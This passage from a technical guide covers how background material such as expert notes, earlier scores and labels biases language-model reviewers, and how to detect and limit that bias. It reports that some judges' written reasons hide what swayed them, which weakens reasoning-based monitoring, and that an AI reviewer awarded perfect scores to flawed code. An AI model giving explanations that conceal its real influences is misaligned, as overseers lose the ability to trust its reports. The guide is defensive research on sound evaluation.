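The guard instruction's 5% may be close to the best possible result, since some close calls change between sets of runs even without a note. But Brown and colleagues wrote the guard instruction and the learned skill knowing what kind of note the reviewer would see, and they expect remedies written without that knowledge to do worse.

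Whether the guard instruction is worth using depends on how good the notes are. By the calculation used earlier for expert notes, notes that are right with probability q change the reviewer's accuracy by

7.5q − 13.5(1 − q)

percentage points without the guard and 3.0q − 3.75(1 − q) with it. The guard gives the better result when q is below about 68%. For notes that are right 90% of the time, it would reduce the benefit from 5.4 points to 2.3. An organisation might accept that cost to get a more independent second opinion, but it should not expect the instruction to improve accuracy when its experts are good.

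### Whether the written reasoning reveals the influence

If a reviewer wrote down what had swayed it, a person could leave the material in and discard the affected reviews. Gupta and colleagues found no such statement in DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning. Besides the doubts about their word search, their full tables list only about 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts the model should have given when consequences were stated, so some of the reasoning may have been missing or incomplete. The result also comes from only one, fairly small reasoning model.

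*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on short written justifications. Six models judged which of two texts was better and gave a brief reason. Each text had an invented label, and the researchers then swapped the labels. The verdict shift here is the change in how often the model chose the first text. Each figure comes from 100 pairs of factual answers or 100 pairs of stories.

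| Reviewer | Labels | Texts | Verdict shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Answers | −3 | 46% |
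| Gemma-3-27B | Black or white author | Answers | 0 | 25% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts depended heavily on the date, but its explanations never mentioned it. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, even though swapping that label hardly changed its choices. Searching the explanations for mentions of a label would therefore have missed the largest effects and flagged the smallest. Even where Qwen3-235B cited the date, it was no less biased than GPT-4o, which never did. The prompt asked only for a brief explanation, so some of these omissions may be due to lack of space.

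Models that write long reasoning before answering more often mention what influenced them, at least when it is a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), twelve such models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the answers it had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. A second way of grading the reasoning gave 97.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the figures depend partly on what counts as a mention. At the average rate, a person who relied on mentions to find influenced answers would miss about three in ten.

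Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily dishonest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can reflect how a model reached its answer without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check without having relied on it. This objection matters for claims about honesty, but it doesn't make mentions a reliable way to detect contamination. For that, the model would have to mention the material whenever it changed the verdict and only in those cases.

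Whether a review mentions the influence of background material may also depend on the material. Some of the reviewers tested by Brown and colleagues wrote that they were deferring to the expert, perhaps because that sounds like a respectable reason. Such a statement is a good reason to repeat the review without the note, though its absence doesn't make the verdict trustworthy.

### Where anchoring arises inside a model

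Huang and colleagues looked for the influence inside the model instead, using causal tracing. This method disrupts a model's internal activity, then restores it one part at a time to find which parts bring back the original answer. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions where a number, called the anchor, had clearly moved the answer. The anchor's words mattered only before the model's middle layers, so they called the effect shallow.

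Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that this does not hold for every model. They gave two Qwen and two Llama models 100 estimation questions with nine answer options each. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine came first, with either a number or a row of Xs of the same length. For each prompt they computed

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor's answer)

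where a logit is the model's raw score for an option before it converts the scores into probabilities. The number lowered m in all four models, which means that the anchor's value became more competitive with the correct one. The row of Xs kept the sentence and removed only the number, so the number itself must have caused the change. Kapetanovic and colleagues had no control of this kind.

The researchers then estimated which connections between the model's components produced the effect. These were concentrated in earlier layers in Llama and in middle and later layers in Qwen. About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors, and connections selected with low anchors also explained most of the effect of high ones. A repair inside the model might therefore work against both low and high anchors, but it might stop working after further training. When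 the researchers kept 5% of the connections in the base Qwen model, those selected for low anchors in that model recovered 92% of the effect, while those selected in its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%.

Instruction tuning also did not make these models ignore the number. The tuned Qwen model moved further toward both low and high anchors than the base model did. The experiments used small models and trivia questions and did not test warnings, so they cannot explain why GPT-4.1 resisted wrong labels better than low scores. They show that an irrelevant number can change how strongly a model favors one answer over another, even when its final answer is still correct.

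Owusu and Feldman report in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* that models resist anchors better when they are confident, whether or not they are right. A reviewer model's verdicts are therefore most open to influence when they are close calls.

### A panel that reads the same prompt

Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces only the errors that differ between reviewers, so it doesn't correct a bias they all share. Suppose an earlier score lowers every reviewer's score by 0.4, and each reviewer also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging nine reviewers reduces the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.2, but the average score is still expected to be 0.4 too low.

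Reviewer models shift by different amounts. In the main experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the mean shifts of the eight models ranged from −0.01 to −0.71. A panel of all eight would have had an average shift of about −0.25, a smaller bias than Claude-4.5-Sonnet's alone but a larger one than Llama-3.3-70B's. Opposite biases can cancel, as they might for some of the judges that Guerra and colleagues showed other agents' opinions, but a developer cannot assume that they will.

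Panels share errors even without a misleading note. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. In one example with 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses, counting each vote separately gave a test statistic of 2.03, above the usual threshold of 1.96, but counting each pair once gave only 1.52.

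Sampling one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes by Qwen3 models correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

Weighting the votes can improve a panel, though mostly by favouring its better members. When Kuai and colleagues combined three judges, a simple majority was 84.7% accurate, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%. Adding a penalty for shared errors raised it only to 88.2%. Such weights also could not remove a bias that every member gets from the same note. If a panel has to include the note, showing it to only some of the reviewers would at least let the developer compare the two groups.

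### When the material has to stay

Sometimes a developer cannot remove the material, for example because a commercial tool inserts the earlier label or because the requirements and an old score are in the same locked document. A warning is worth trying in these cases, since it takes little effort and helped with both the compliance labels and the expert notes. It should name the material and tell the reviewer what to do with it. The developer should then test the reviewer with the warning on some of the developer's own work, with and without the material, using copies made for the test if necessary. The warning is worth keeping only if it narrows the gap between the two sets of results. The developer should test step-by-step reasoning in the same way, because it made the shift larger on the one summary tested.

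The developer may still be able to change the material's wording and attribution. "The agent failed" could become "check whether the agent finished", and a label from a lightweight classifier should not be presented as an expert's assessment. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, requests to check and less authoritative sources had much smaller effects than an expert's confident assertion. If the tool allows two calls, the developer can collect a verdict in the first and add the material in the second.

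A human should check verdicts near the pass mark, because a small remaining shift can reverse them. The record of each review should also list any earlier scores, labels or opinions the reviewer saw, so that nobody treats its agreement with them as independent confirmation.

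## How to limit a reviewer to the inputs it needs

A warning leaves the misleading material in the prompt and tries to limit its effect. Removing the material is more dependable, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it wherever the workflow allows. But a developer who removes too much ends up with an output-only reviewer, which misses errors or objects to sound work. The following procedure helps to decide what stays:

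1. Write down the question the review must answer.
2. List everything that could change the correct answer.
3. Supply the work, the rubric and the items on that list, and nothing else.
4. Use a fresh session for each piece of work.
5. Record the verdict before releasing any other material.

### Choosing the inputs

If the reviewer's question is vague, you can't list the inputs it needs. The answer to "Is this summary good?" could depend on almost anything, but the answer to "Does the article support every statement in this summary?" depends only on the summary and the article. A precise question can also reduce false positives. When Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a response satisfied every constraint in its instruction, instead of whether the response was good, the share of satisfied constraints that the model complained about fell from 55% to 41%. However, the revisions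 based on its complaints were no better overall.

The second step is to imagine changing one input while the work stays the same. If the correct verdict could change, the reviewer needs that input. By this test, the reviewer of a summary needs the article but not last week's score.

Kumar and colleagues state a formal version of this test for parts of the source material. Let w be the source, h(w) the part of it that the reviewer receives, and a(y, w) whether work y is acceptable given w. The selection is adequate if, for any two possible sources w and w′,

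h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

A selection from a source is adequate only if any two versions of the source that look the same to the reviewer call for the same verdict on any work. Suppose a reviewer checks replies to customers about refunds and receives only the refund section of a 40-page policy. Two versions of the policy that differ only in their delivery charges look the same to this reviewer, but this is harmless because delivery charges can't change the verdict. If the delivery section also sets a different refund deadline for damaged parcels, the selection is inadequate, and even an excellent reviewer will misjudge some replies about damaged parcels.

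Some documents mix requirements with irrelevant remarks. A developer can copy the requirements into a separate list and withhold the rest, but may miss a requirement. The developer can also withhold opinions about the work until the reviewer has given a first verdict.

Reviewing each item in a fresh session keeps the reviewer from seeing the verdicts on other items or the conversation that produced the work. Experiments have found that each of these can shift a review. However, the developer pays to send the rubric and source again with every item.

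### Where the last step comes from

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield, and several other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron used this error to test whether a story about a case can change an expert's conclusion (*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, 2006).

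Five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, had agreed to be tested at an unannounced time within the following year. A colleague then gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Each pair actually came from a case in which that expert had declared a match five years earlier. The experts had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background and consider only the prints. Three declared a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one declared a match again.

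Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. But the sample was tiny and the story unusually strong. The five experts also did not re-examine any prints without a story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. The effect was smaller in a later experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, where fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), background information made experts more reluctant to declare a match, and influenced them less than it did untrained people. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies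 across 14 forensic disciplines.

Some crime laboratories now give examiners only "task relevant" information. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how fingerprint examiners in these laboratories see the prints and learn nothing else about the investigation. A confession is evidence of guilt, so critics of this restriction have a point when they say that context makes decisions more accurate. But the court will normally hear about the confession too, and if it has also influenced the fingerprint match, the court counts it twice. The article also reports a statistical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare matches on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

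Even relevant information can bias an examiner. Someone who has studied a suspect's clear print may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking, which *Biased and Biasing* describes, reduces this risk by having examiners study the evidence from the scene before they see the suspect's material. The FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because an official investigation had found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

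An expanded version of the method covers all kinds of expert evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with the material that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, forms an opinion of the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

### What carries over to language models

Withholding background material is easier with a model than with a person. An examiner cannot forget the material after reading it, so the laboratory has to withhold it from the start. With a model, a developer can make a new call without the material at any time, and a program can save the first verdict where the model cannot change it.

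If the developer adds the delayed material to the same conversation, the conversation will still contain the first verdict, and models often stick to what they wrote earlier. The developer can avoid this by making a new call that includes all the material but not the first verdict. Verdicts also vary between runs, so one changed verdict is weak evidence that the delayed material caused the change. Running each version several times gives a better estimate of the material's effect.

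No published experiment appears to have tested linear sequential unmasking on language models. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) comes closest. It had the reviewer solve the task before seeing anyone else's solution. This delays access to the work under review instead of the background material, but like linear sequential unmasking, it tests whether committing to something early protects a verdict.

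Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small programming tasks in twelve rounds of eight solutions each. The two best solutions from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of each solution's score came from a set of tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which used a standard review prompt from the software package DeepEval. A second set of tests, which did not affect the score, checked whether the solutions were correct.

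One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 solutions each, 90 and 93 solutions got high scores but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the reviewer, Opus, cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When Opus had to write its own solution first and compare the others with it, such failures fell to zero in both runs.

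On a second task, which was to read written durations, the same change increased failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus's own solution accepted some invalid durations, and in one run the final solutions were exactly as inaccurate as Opus's. Two other tasks were too easy to show any difference.

Gozel recommends checking in advance whether the reviewer can solve the task. In that check, Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the design may have succeeded on that task partly by luck. The results fit the earlier finding that a reviewer's own answer is a useful reference only when it is right. Sequential unmasking carries less risk of relying on a wrong answer because the reviewer starts from the work and its source and does not have to produce its own answer.

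A developer who wants a staged review will probably have to build it. Gozel examined the default prompts of eight popular evaluation packages and found 24 that could use the commit-first design. All 24 put the question, the work and any reference answer into a single call.

### How much of the source to supply, and in what form

Long sources are expensive, and reviewers sometimes use them poorly. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested several ways of presenting the same source to Gemini 2.5 Flash as it reviewed 166 answers from RAGTruth. In every case, the reviewer also had the user's question and a structured list of requirements.

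| Form of the source | Share of errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Whole source, sentences numbered, citation required for each complaint | about 92% | 2.88 |
| A text version of a graph linking claims to evidence | 97.9% | about 18 |

With only the nearest sentences, which made up 11% of the source, the reviewer found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. It also made 11% more false complaints, so the test missed the target that the researchers had set in advance. At that rate, the reviewer would make 370 additional false complaints per thousand sound answers. When it received the other 89% of the source instead, its false complaints nearly tripled, so the choice of sentences matters much more than the amount of text.

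Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation cut false positives by 14% but lowered the share of errors found by half a percentage point. This takes little effort and lets a person check each complaint quickly. The graph, which a small model had built to link each claim to possible evidence, raised the share of errors found but made the reviewer flag far too much. Each result comes from a single run with one reviewer on one dataset.

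The same experiments included versions without the source, the question or the list of requirements. To separate their effects, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each item over every possible order of adding them. Adding the source accounted for the whole improvement in errors found (32 percentage points), while adding the list of requirements removed the most false positives (3.59 per error-free answer). Adding the question improved neither measure. The researchers chose this analysis after a broader prediction, which also included the type of reviewer, had failed.

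Giving the reviewer more detail about possible errors did not always help. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, a list of 25 error types raised the detection rate by about 8 points but the false positive rate by 19. A short list of the work's requirements is therefore a better choice than a long list of possible errors.

Choosing source excerpts by their similarity to a work's claims is a poor way to find omissions. If a summary leaves out a drug's most serious side effect, none of the summary's claims will resemble the source sentence describing that effect, so the reviewer will probably not see it. A check for completeness therefore has to start from the source.

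### Listing the facts before anyone sees the work

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, tested such a method on AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from the transcript of a consultation. The main test set contained 293 notes with one fact deliberately removed, 202 with one addition or alteration, and 112 complete notes for comparison.

Eight simple reviewer designs, all using the same GPT-family model, had both the note and the transcript. They scored notes with added or altered content below the complete version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with an omission, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. So the reviewers largely failed to notice omissions even with the source in the prompt. The researchers suggest that an omission leaves no text to point to. They gave the reviewer something to look for instead:

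1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model receives the transcript and the list. It removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
3. The checking model receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent.
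4. For facts marked absent, another call searches the note again and must quote any passage it finds. A program accepts the correction only if the quotation occurs in the note.

The system flags a note if any critical fact is still absent.

The first two stages must not receive the note, because the list could then drift towards the note's contents. The functions that build their prompts have no access to it. A program also takes 120 characters from the beginning, middle and end of every note for that consultation, and stops the run if any of these samples appears in the prompt. This check found no leaks in the 74 calls of the confirmation test, though it would catch copied text but not a paraphrase. The checking model does not receive the severity grades, because they might influence how hard it looks for a fact.

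| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Staged process | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call that lists the facts, then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the staged process would flag about 25 of them, along with 24 complete notes. The single call would flag 37 of them, along with 56 complete notes. The single call cost about a tenth as much ($0.046 per note against $0.45), but its score did not show which fact was missing, as the staged process did. Both found a larger share of critical omissions than of omissions overall, 40% for the staged process and 59% for the single call.

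The single call saw the note and the transcript together from the start and still found more omissions. The study therefore supports listing facts and checking each one, but it does not show that hiding the note during the first stages helps. Testing that would require running the same extraction with and without the note. In another control, an ordinary reviewer that was given the list but still asked for one overall score achieved only about a third of the improvement. Most of the rest came from asking for a verdict on each fact.

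The staged process also has serious gaps. It flagged none of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those with no known fault, so its low false-alarm rate did not hold in practice. A physician who examined ten disputed cases agreed with the process's results in all of them, but the physician was one of the study's authors.

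### Splitting the review

The staged process checked for missing facts, which made it poor at noticing invented ones. A score based on how many facts the note covered does not fall when the note includes an invented fact. That score was lower for the flawed note in only 66% of pairs with added or altered content, compared with 94% for the best simple design. The researchers conclude that such a process needs a second reviewer to check that the transcript supports what the note contains.

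A review can also be split into checks that need the source and checks that don't. For a news summary, one reviewer could read only the summary and look for bad grammar, unclear references and contradictions within it. Another could also receive the article and check every claim against it. The results of Kumar and colleagues favour this division, since the source helped their reviewer find errors whose evidence was outside the work but made it worse at finding errors whose evidence was inside. But they compared whole reviews with and without the source, and did not test two specialised reviewers together.

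The reviewer that doesn't see the article needs an instruction not to judge facts. Otherwise it may object to most of the correct sentences, as an output-only reviewer did earlier. The developer should also keep the two lists of complaints separate instead of taking a vote, because the reviewers answer different questions. If one finds bad grammar and the other finds no factual errors, they don't disagree. Using two reviewers requires an extra call, and both may miss an error that involves style and fact together.

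Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes a related split for computational research. Authors would submit their code, data and a short list of claims, each with the script that is supposed to support it. A system controlled by the conference would run the scripts and report how well the results support each claim. Human reviewers would read this report instead of the authors' account, then judge whether the work is new and important. In one invented example, the authors claim their method works on real 5G networks, but the system marks the claim as unsupported because no script tests it.

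The proposal has no experimental results. A generated report could also introduce bias, since every reviewer would read the same summary and could be misled by the same mistake. Chen would therefore link each statement to the code and results behind it so that reviewers can check it.

### Removing names and other metadata

Author names, model names, dates, attempt numbers and earlier scores usually don't affect which verdict is correct. A script can remove them from the prompt, but it should treat every item the same way. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges preferred answers labeled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, with "unknown" last. Writing "unknown" only where an author is missing could put that work at a disadvantage. Leaving the field out for every item avoids this problem.

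Dates need more thought because they are sometimes part of the source. For example, a reviewer may need to know which version of a tax rule applied when an accountant wrote a report. The developer can then supply that version and omit the report's date, unless the reviewer must check the date itself.

A paper can still contain clues to its author after the name is removed. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training, along with five possible authors from the same field. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first in 42% of cases and LLaMA3-70B in about 40%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers were right in 11% of cases, which is below chance, so the comparison with people probably exaggerates the models' advantage.

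The task was also easier than naming an author without a list of candidates, because the list always included the true name. It became harder when the other candidates worked on very similar topics. More importantly, the experiment showed that models can identify authors when asked, but not that they do so during a review or change their scores as a result. Newer models may be better at identifying authors. Popov found that some reviewers also favour their own model family's writing when no name is attached.

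Rewriting the work in a neutral style might hide more, but then the reviewer would no longer be assessing the author's text. Removing names is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes the most direct clue, but it doesn't justify calling the review fully anonymous.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has changed the program that calculates a library's late fees. The library charges 50p for each day a book is late, but a new rule waives the fee for books returned no more than three days late. The reviewer has to answer the question "Does the new code charge the fees that the requirements specify and leave everything else unchanged?"

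| Input | Decision | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new code, with the functions that use it | Given | The change could break something elsewhere | A longer prompt |
| Requirements, copied from the request and numbered | Given | The same code could be wrong under different requirements | Someone may overlook a requirement when copying |
| Current fee policy | Given | It covers cases that the request does not mention | Someone has to confirm that it is current |
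| Test results | Delayed | They are evidence, but only about the cases tested | The reviewer may raise doubts that a test would settle |
| Agent's description of the change | Delayed | The reviewer might read the intended behaviour into the code | The reviewer may object to deliberate choices |
| Colleague's note: "The waiver looks fine to me" | Delayed | It is an opinion about the answer | The first verdict cannot benefit from the colleague's knowledge |
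| Conversation in which the agent wrote the code | Withheld | Its arguments could persuade the reviewer, and the requirements are already on the list | The reviewer cannot see why the agent made an unusual choice |
| Previous version's score and the attempt number | Withheld | They do not affect whether this version is correct | A separate check must confirm that earlier faults are gone |
| Names of the agent and its developer | Withheld | The same code is equally correct from anyone | Someone has to remove them, and the style may still give clues |
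| Release deadline | Withheld | The rubric already sets how strict to be | None, if the rubric is clear |
| Another programmer's solution | Withheld | Many different programs could be correct | The reviewer gets less help if the problem is difficult |

In the first call, the reviewer must cite a line of code and a numbered requirement for each complaint. It finds that the code charges a fee when `days_late >= 3`. A reader who returns a book exactly three days late would pay £1.50, although the rule waives the fee. The reviewer fails the change, and a program saves the verdict.

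A new call then adds the test results, the description and the colleague's note. All the tests pass, and the reviewer now approves the change, citing the tests and the colleague. Anyone who saw only the second review would have little reason to doubt it. Because both reviews are on record, the team can see that the verdicts differ and examine the disputed line. The tests cover books two and four days late, but not three, so the first verdict was right.

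The delayed material could also have corrected a mistake. If the description had pointed to another function that waives the fee on the third day, the first complaint would have been wrong, and the team could have confirmed this by running the code. The team should decide in advance that the first verdict stands unless the new material contains a specific fact that someone can check, rather than just a colleague's approval.

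The second call roughly doubles the cost of the review. A team might save money by making it only when the first verdict is "fail". But then the delayed material could overturn rejections but never approvals, which would make the process more lenient. Making the second call for a random sample of all changes avoids this.

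## How to test a review process for contamination

The effects in the experiments so far varied so much between models, tasks and wordings that a team cannot look up the size of the effect in its own review process. It can measure it, though, with a few hundred works and a few thousand model calls. Suppose a model passes or fails code changes, and its prompt often includes a note from a colleague who looked at the change first. To find out whether the note alters verdicts, the team can proceed as follows:

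1. Collect works like those the reviewer normally sees, both acceptable and flawed.
2. Establish the correct verdict on each work without using a judge model.
3. Prepare two prompts for each work that differ only in the note.
4. Run each prompt several times in fresh sessions, and take the majority verdict.
5. Repeat the runs without the note, then with a neutral text in its place, then with a note that points the other way.
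6. Compare the verdicts work by work.

Correct verdicts can come from a program that runs the code, from planted faults, or from people. The people must not see the note either, or it may influence their verdicts.

A program should assemble the prompts, because someone editing them by hand can easily change a heading or a line break by accident. Kumar and colleagues kept their prompts identical to the byte except for the block under test. It also helps to run the calls with and without the note in random order. If the team runs all the calls without the note on Monday and the rest on Friday, a model update on Wednesday could look like an effect of the note.

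Repeating each call and taking the majority verdict removes much of the randomness. If the reviewer passes a work in 90% of calls and fails it in 10%, two single calls disagree 18% of the time, but two majority verdicts, each from three calls, disagree only about 5% of the time.

Some calls return no usable verdict. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) extracted verdicts from free text, and about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed to parse. Ayyagari then switched to a format that allowed only the permitted answers. The team should count failures separately for each prompt, because if the note makes the reviewer write longer answers that the program can't read, leaving those works out could hide part of the effect.

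### The measures, with an example

Suppose the team tests 200 code changes, 100 acceptable and 100 flawed. The note always describes the change as flawed. Without the note, the reviewer passes 78 of the acceptable changes and fails 72 of the flawed ones, so 150 of its verdicts are correct. With the note, 42 verdicts switch from pass to fail, 30 on acceptable changes and 12 on flawed ones. The other verdicts stay the same.

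| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict shift | Pass rate with the note − pass rate without it | 32% − 53% = −21 points |
| Harmful flip rate | Correct verdicts that became wrong ÷ verdicts correct without the note | 30 ÷ 150 = 20% |
| Helpful correction rate | Wrong verdicts that became correct ÷ verdicts wrong without the note | 12 ÷ 50 = 24% |
| Change in accuracy | (Helpful corrections − harmful flips) ÷ all works | (12 − 30) ÷ 200 = −9 points |
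| Agreement with the anchor | Verdicts that match the note ÷ all works | 47% without the note, 68% with it |

The two flip rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in accuracy. The helpful correction rate is higher here, but accuracy still falls from 75% to 66% because the reviewer started with three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones.

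Agreement with the anchor means little without a baseline, since the reviewer matched the note on 47% of works before seeing it. In the compliance data of Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong label on 11.4% of samples without seeing it and on 18.7% with it in the prompt, so the label and its metadata accounted for about seven percentage points. Comparing agreement with a baseline is most useful when the notes differ from work to work. If half favour passing and half favour failing, the verdict shift could be zero even though the reviewer follows every note.

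If the review gives scores, the team uses each work's average score instead of its majority verdict. If the review looks for errors, someone also has to decide whether each complaint refers to a real error. A small model can do this if the team checks it. Kumar and colleagues checked their model by pairing reviews with marked errors from unrelated items, so that no complaint could be a true match. The model accepted none of 298 such pairs on FRANK and 3 of 300 on RAGTruth. This check detects a model that accepts anything, but not one that misses valid complaints.

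### McNemar's test

The loss of nine points could be due to chance. The usual test for paired verdicts is McNemar's, which uses only the works where the verdict was right in one condition and wrong in the other. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that the remaining works don't help to decide whether two accuracies differ. If the note had no effect on accuracy, each changed verdict would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

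*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example small enough to do by hand. Two methods attempt 20 tasks, and the new one succeeds on eight where the old one failed and fails on one where the old one succeeded. If the methods were equally good, these nine differences would be like nine coin tosses. Nine tosses can fall in 512 ways, and ten of these give at least eight heads. Doubling the ten to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of 20 ÷ 512, or 0.039.

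In the code-review example, 42 verdicts changed and 12 of the changes were improvements. The exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(42, 0) + C(42, 1) + … + C(42, 12)] ÷ 2⁴² ≈ 0.008

where C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 42 changed verdicts. A split this uneven would therefore occur less than once in a hundred tests if the note made no difference to accuracy. The exact test is somewhat too cautious, according to Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, who prefer a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.005 here.

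The p-value doesn't measure how large the loss is. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 15 points, so the true loss could be minor or severe. The interval matters even more when the test finds no significant loss, because an estimate of zero with an interval of ten points either way doesn't show that the note is harmless.

McNemar's test can also miss a strong influence on the verdicts. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 78 harmful flips and 81 corrections. The test gives a p-value of about 0.87 because accuracy hardly changed, even though 159 verdicts did. It also doesn't measure how many of those verdicts would have changed without any note.

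### What the controls add

To measure ordinary noise, the team runs the prompt without the note a second time, with the same number of calls per work. Suppose 9 of the 150 correct verdicts become wrong in the repeat, and 7 of the 50 wrong ones become correct. The harmful flip rate without the note is then 6%. The rate with the note was 20%, so the note accounts for only about 14 points, or 21 of the 30 harmful flips.

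The team can also test this difference with McNemar's test. Suppose that of the 150 works the reviewer first judged correctly, 4 flipped in both the repeat and the run with the note, 26 flipped only with the note, and 5 flipped only in the repeat. If the note had no effect, the last two numbers should be about equal. For those 31 works, the test gives a p-value of 0.0002. This comparison would also detect an influence whose harmful and helpful effects cancel out.

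Noise varies too much between models for a team to rely on another team's figure. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical inputs with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used a temperature of 1, two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on identical responses.

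A plain repeat is especially important if the note always contradicts the reviewer's first verdict, as it did in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. On a pass/fail question, any verdict that changes by chance then matches the note, so the reviewer appears to follow the note even when its verdict would have changed anyway. Assigning the notes before the first run avoids this problem.

The neutral text tests whether any extra text in that position would change verdicts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that stability under repeated calls and stability under rewording are separate properties, and that a judge can gain one while losing the other. So a reviewer that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still react to an unimportant addition. The neutral text should match the note in length, position and format but make no claim about the work; it could,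 for example, describe where the file is stored. Brown and colleagues used such a control and found that a note which named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as meaningless text of equal length. This supports their conclusion that the claim in the note was what mattered.

Neutral text is harder to choose when the background material is a document. An unrelated article may not be a neutral control for a source article, because unrelated passages increased false complaints in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. A comparison with no document is therefore still needed.

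Testing both positive and negative notes shows how the notes influence the reviewer. If the reviewer fails more works when the note is negative and passes more when it is positive, it is following the note. If it fails more works in both cases, the presence of a note has made it stricter, and positive notes will not offset negative ones. A team that tested only negative notes could not distinguish these two effects. It could also miss a reviewer that usually passes good work despite a negative note but often passes bad work when the note is positive.

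The complete test has five versions of the prompt: two without a note, one with neutral text and two with notes. Running each version three times on each of 200 works takes 3,000 calls. A team that wants to spend less could start with the two versions without a note and one version with a note, then add the others if the note seems to affect the reviews.

### How many works to test

The number depends on how small a change the team wants to detect and on how many verdicts change between right and wrong. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for paired tests, which one can write as

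N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the change in accuracy, and d is the share of works that the reviewer judges correctly in one condition and wrongly in the other. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ.

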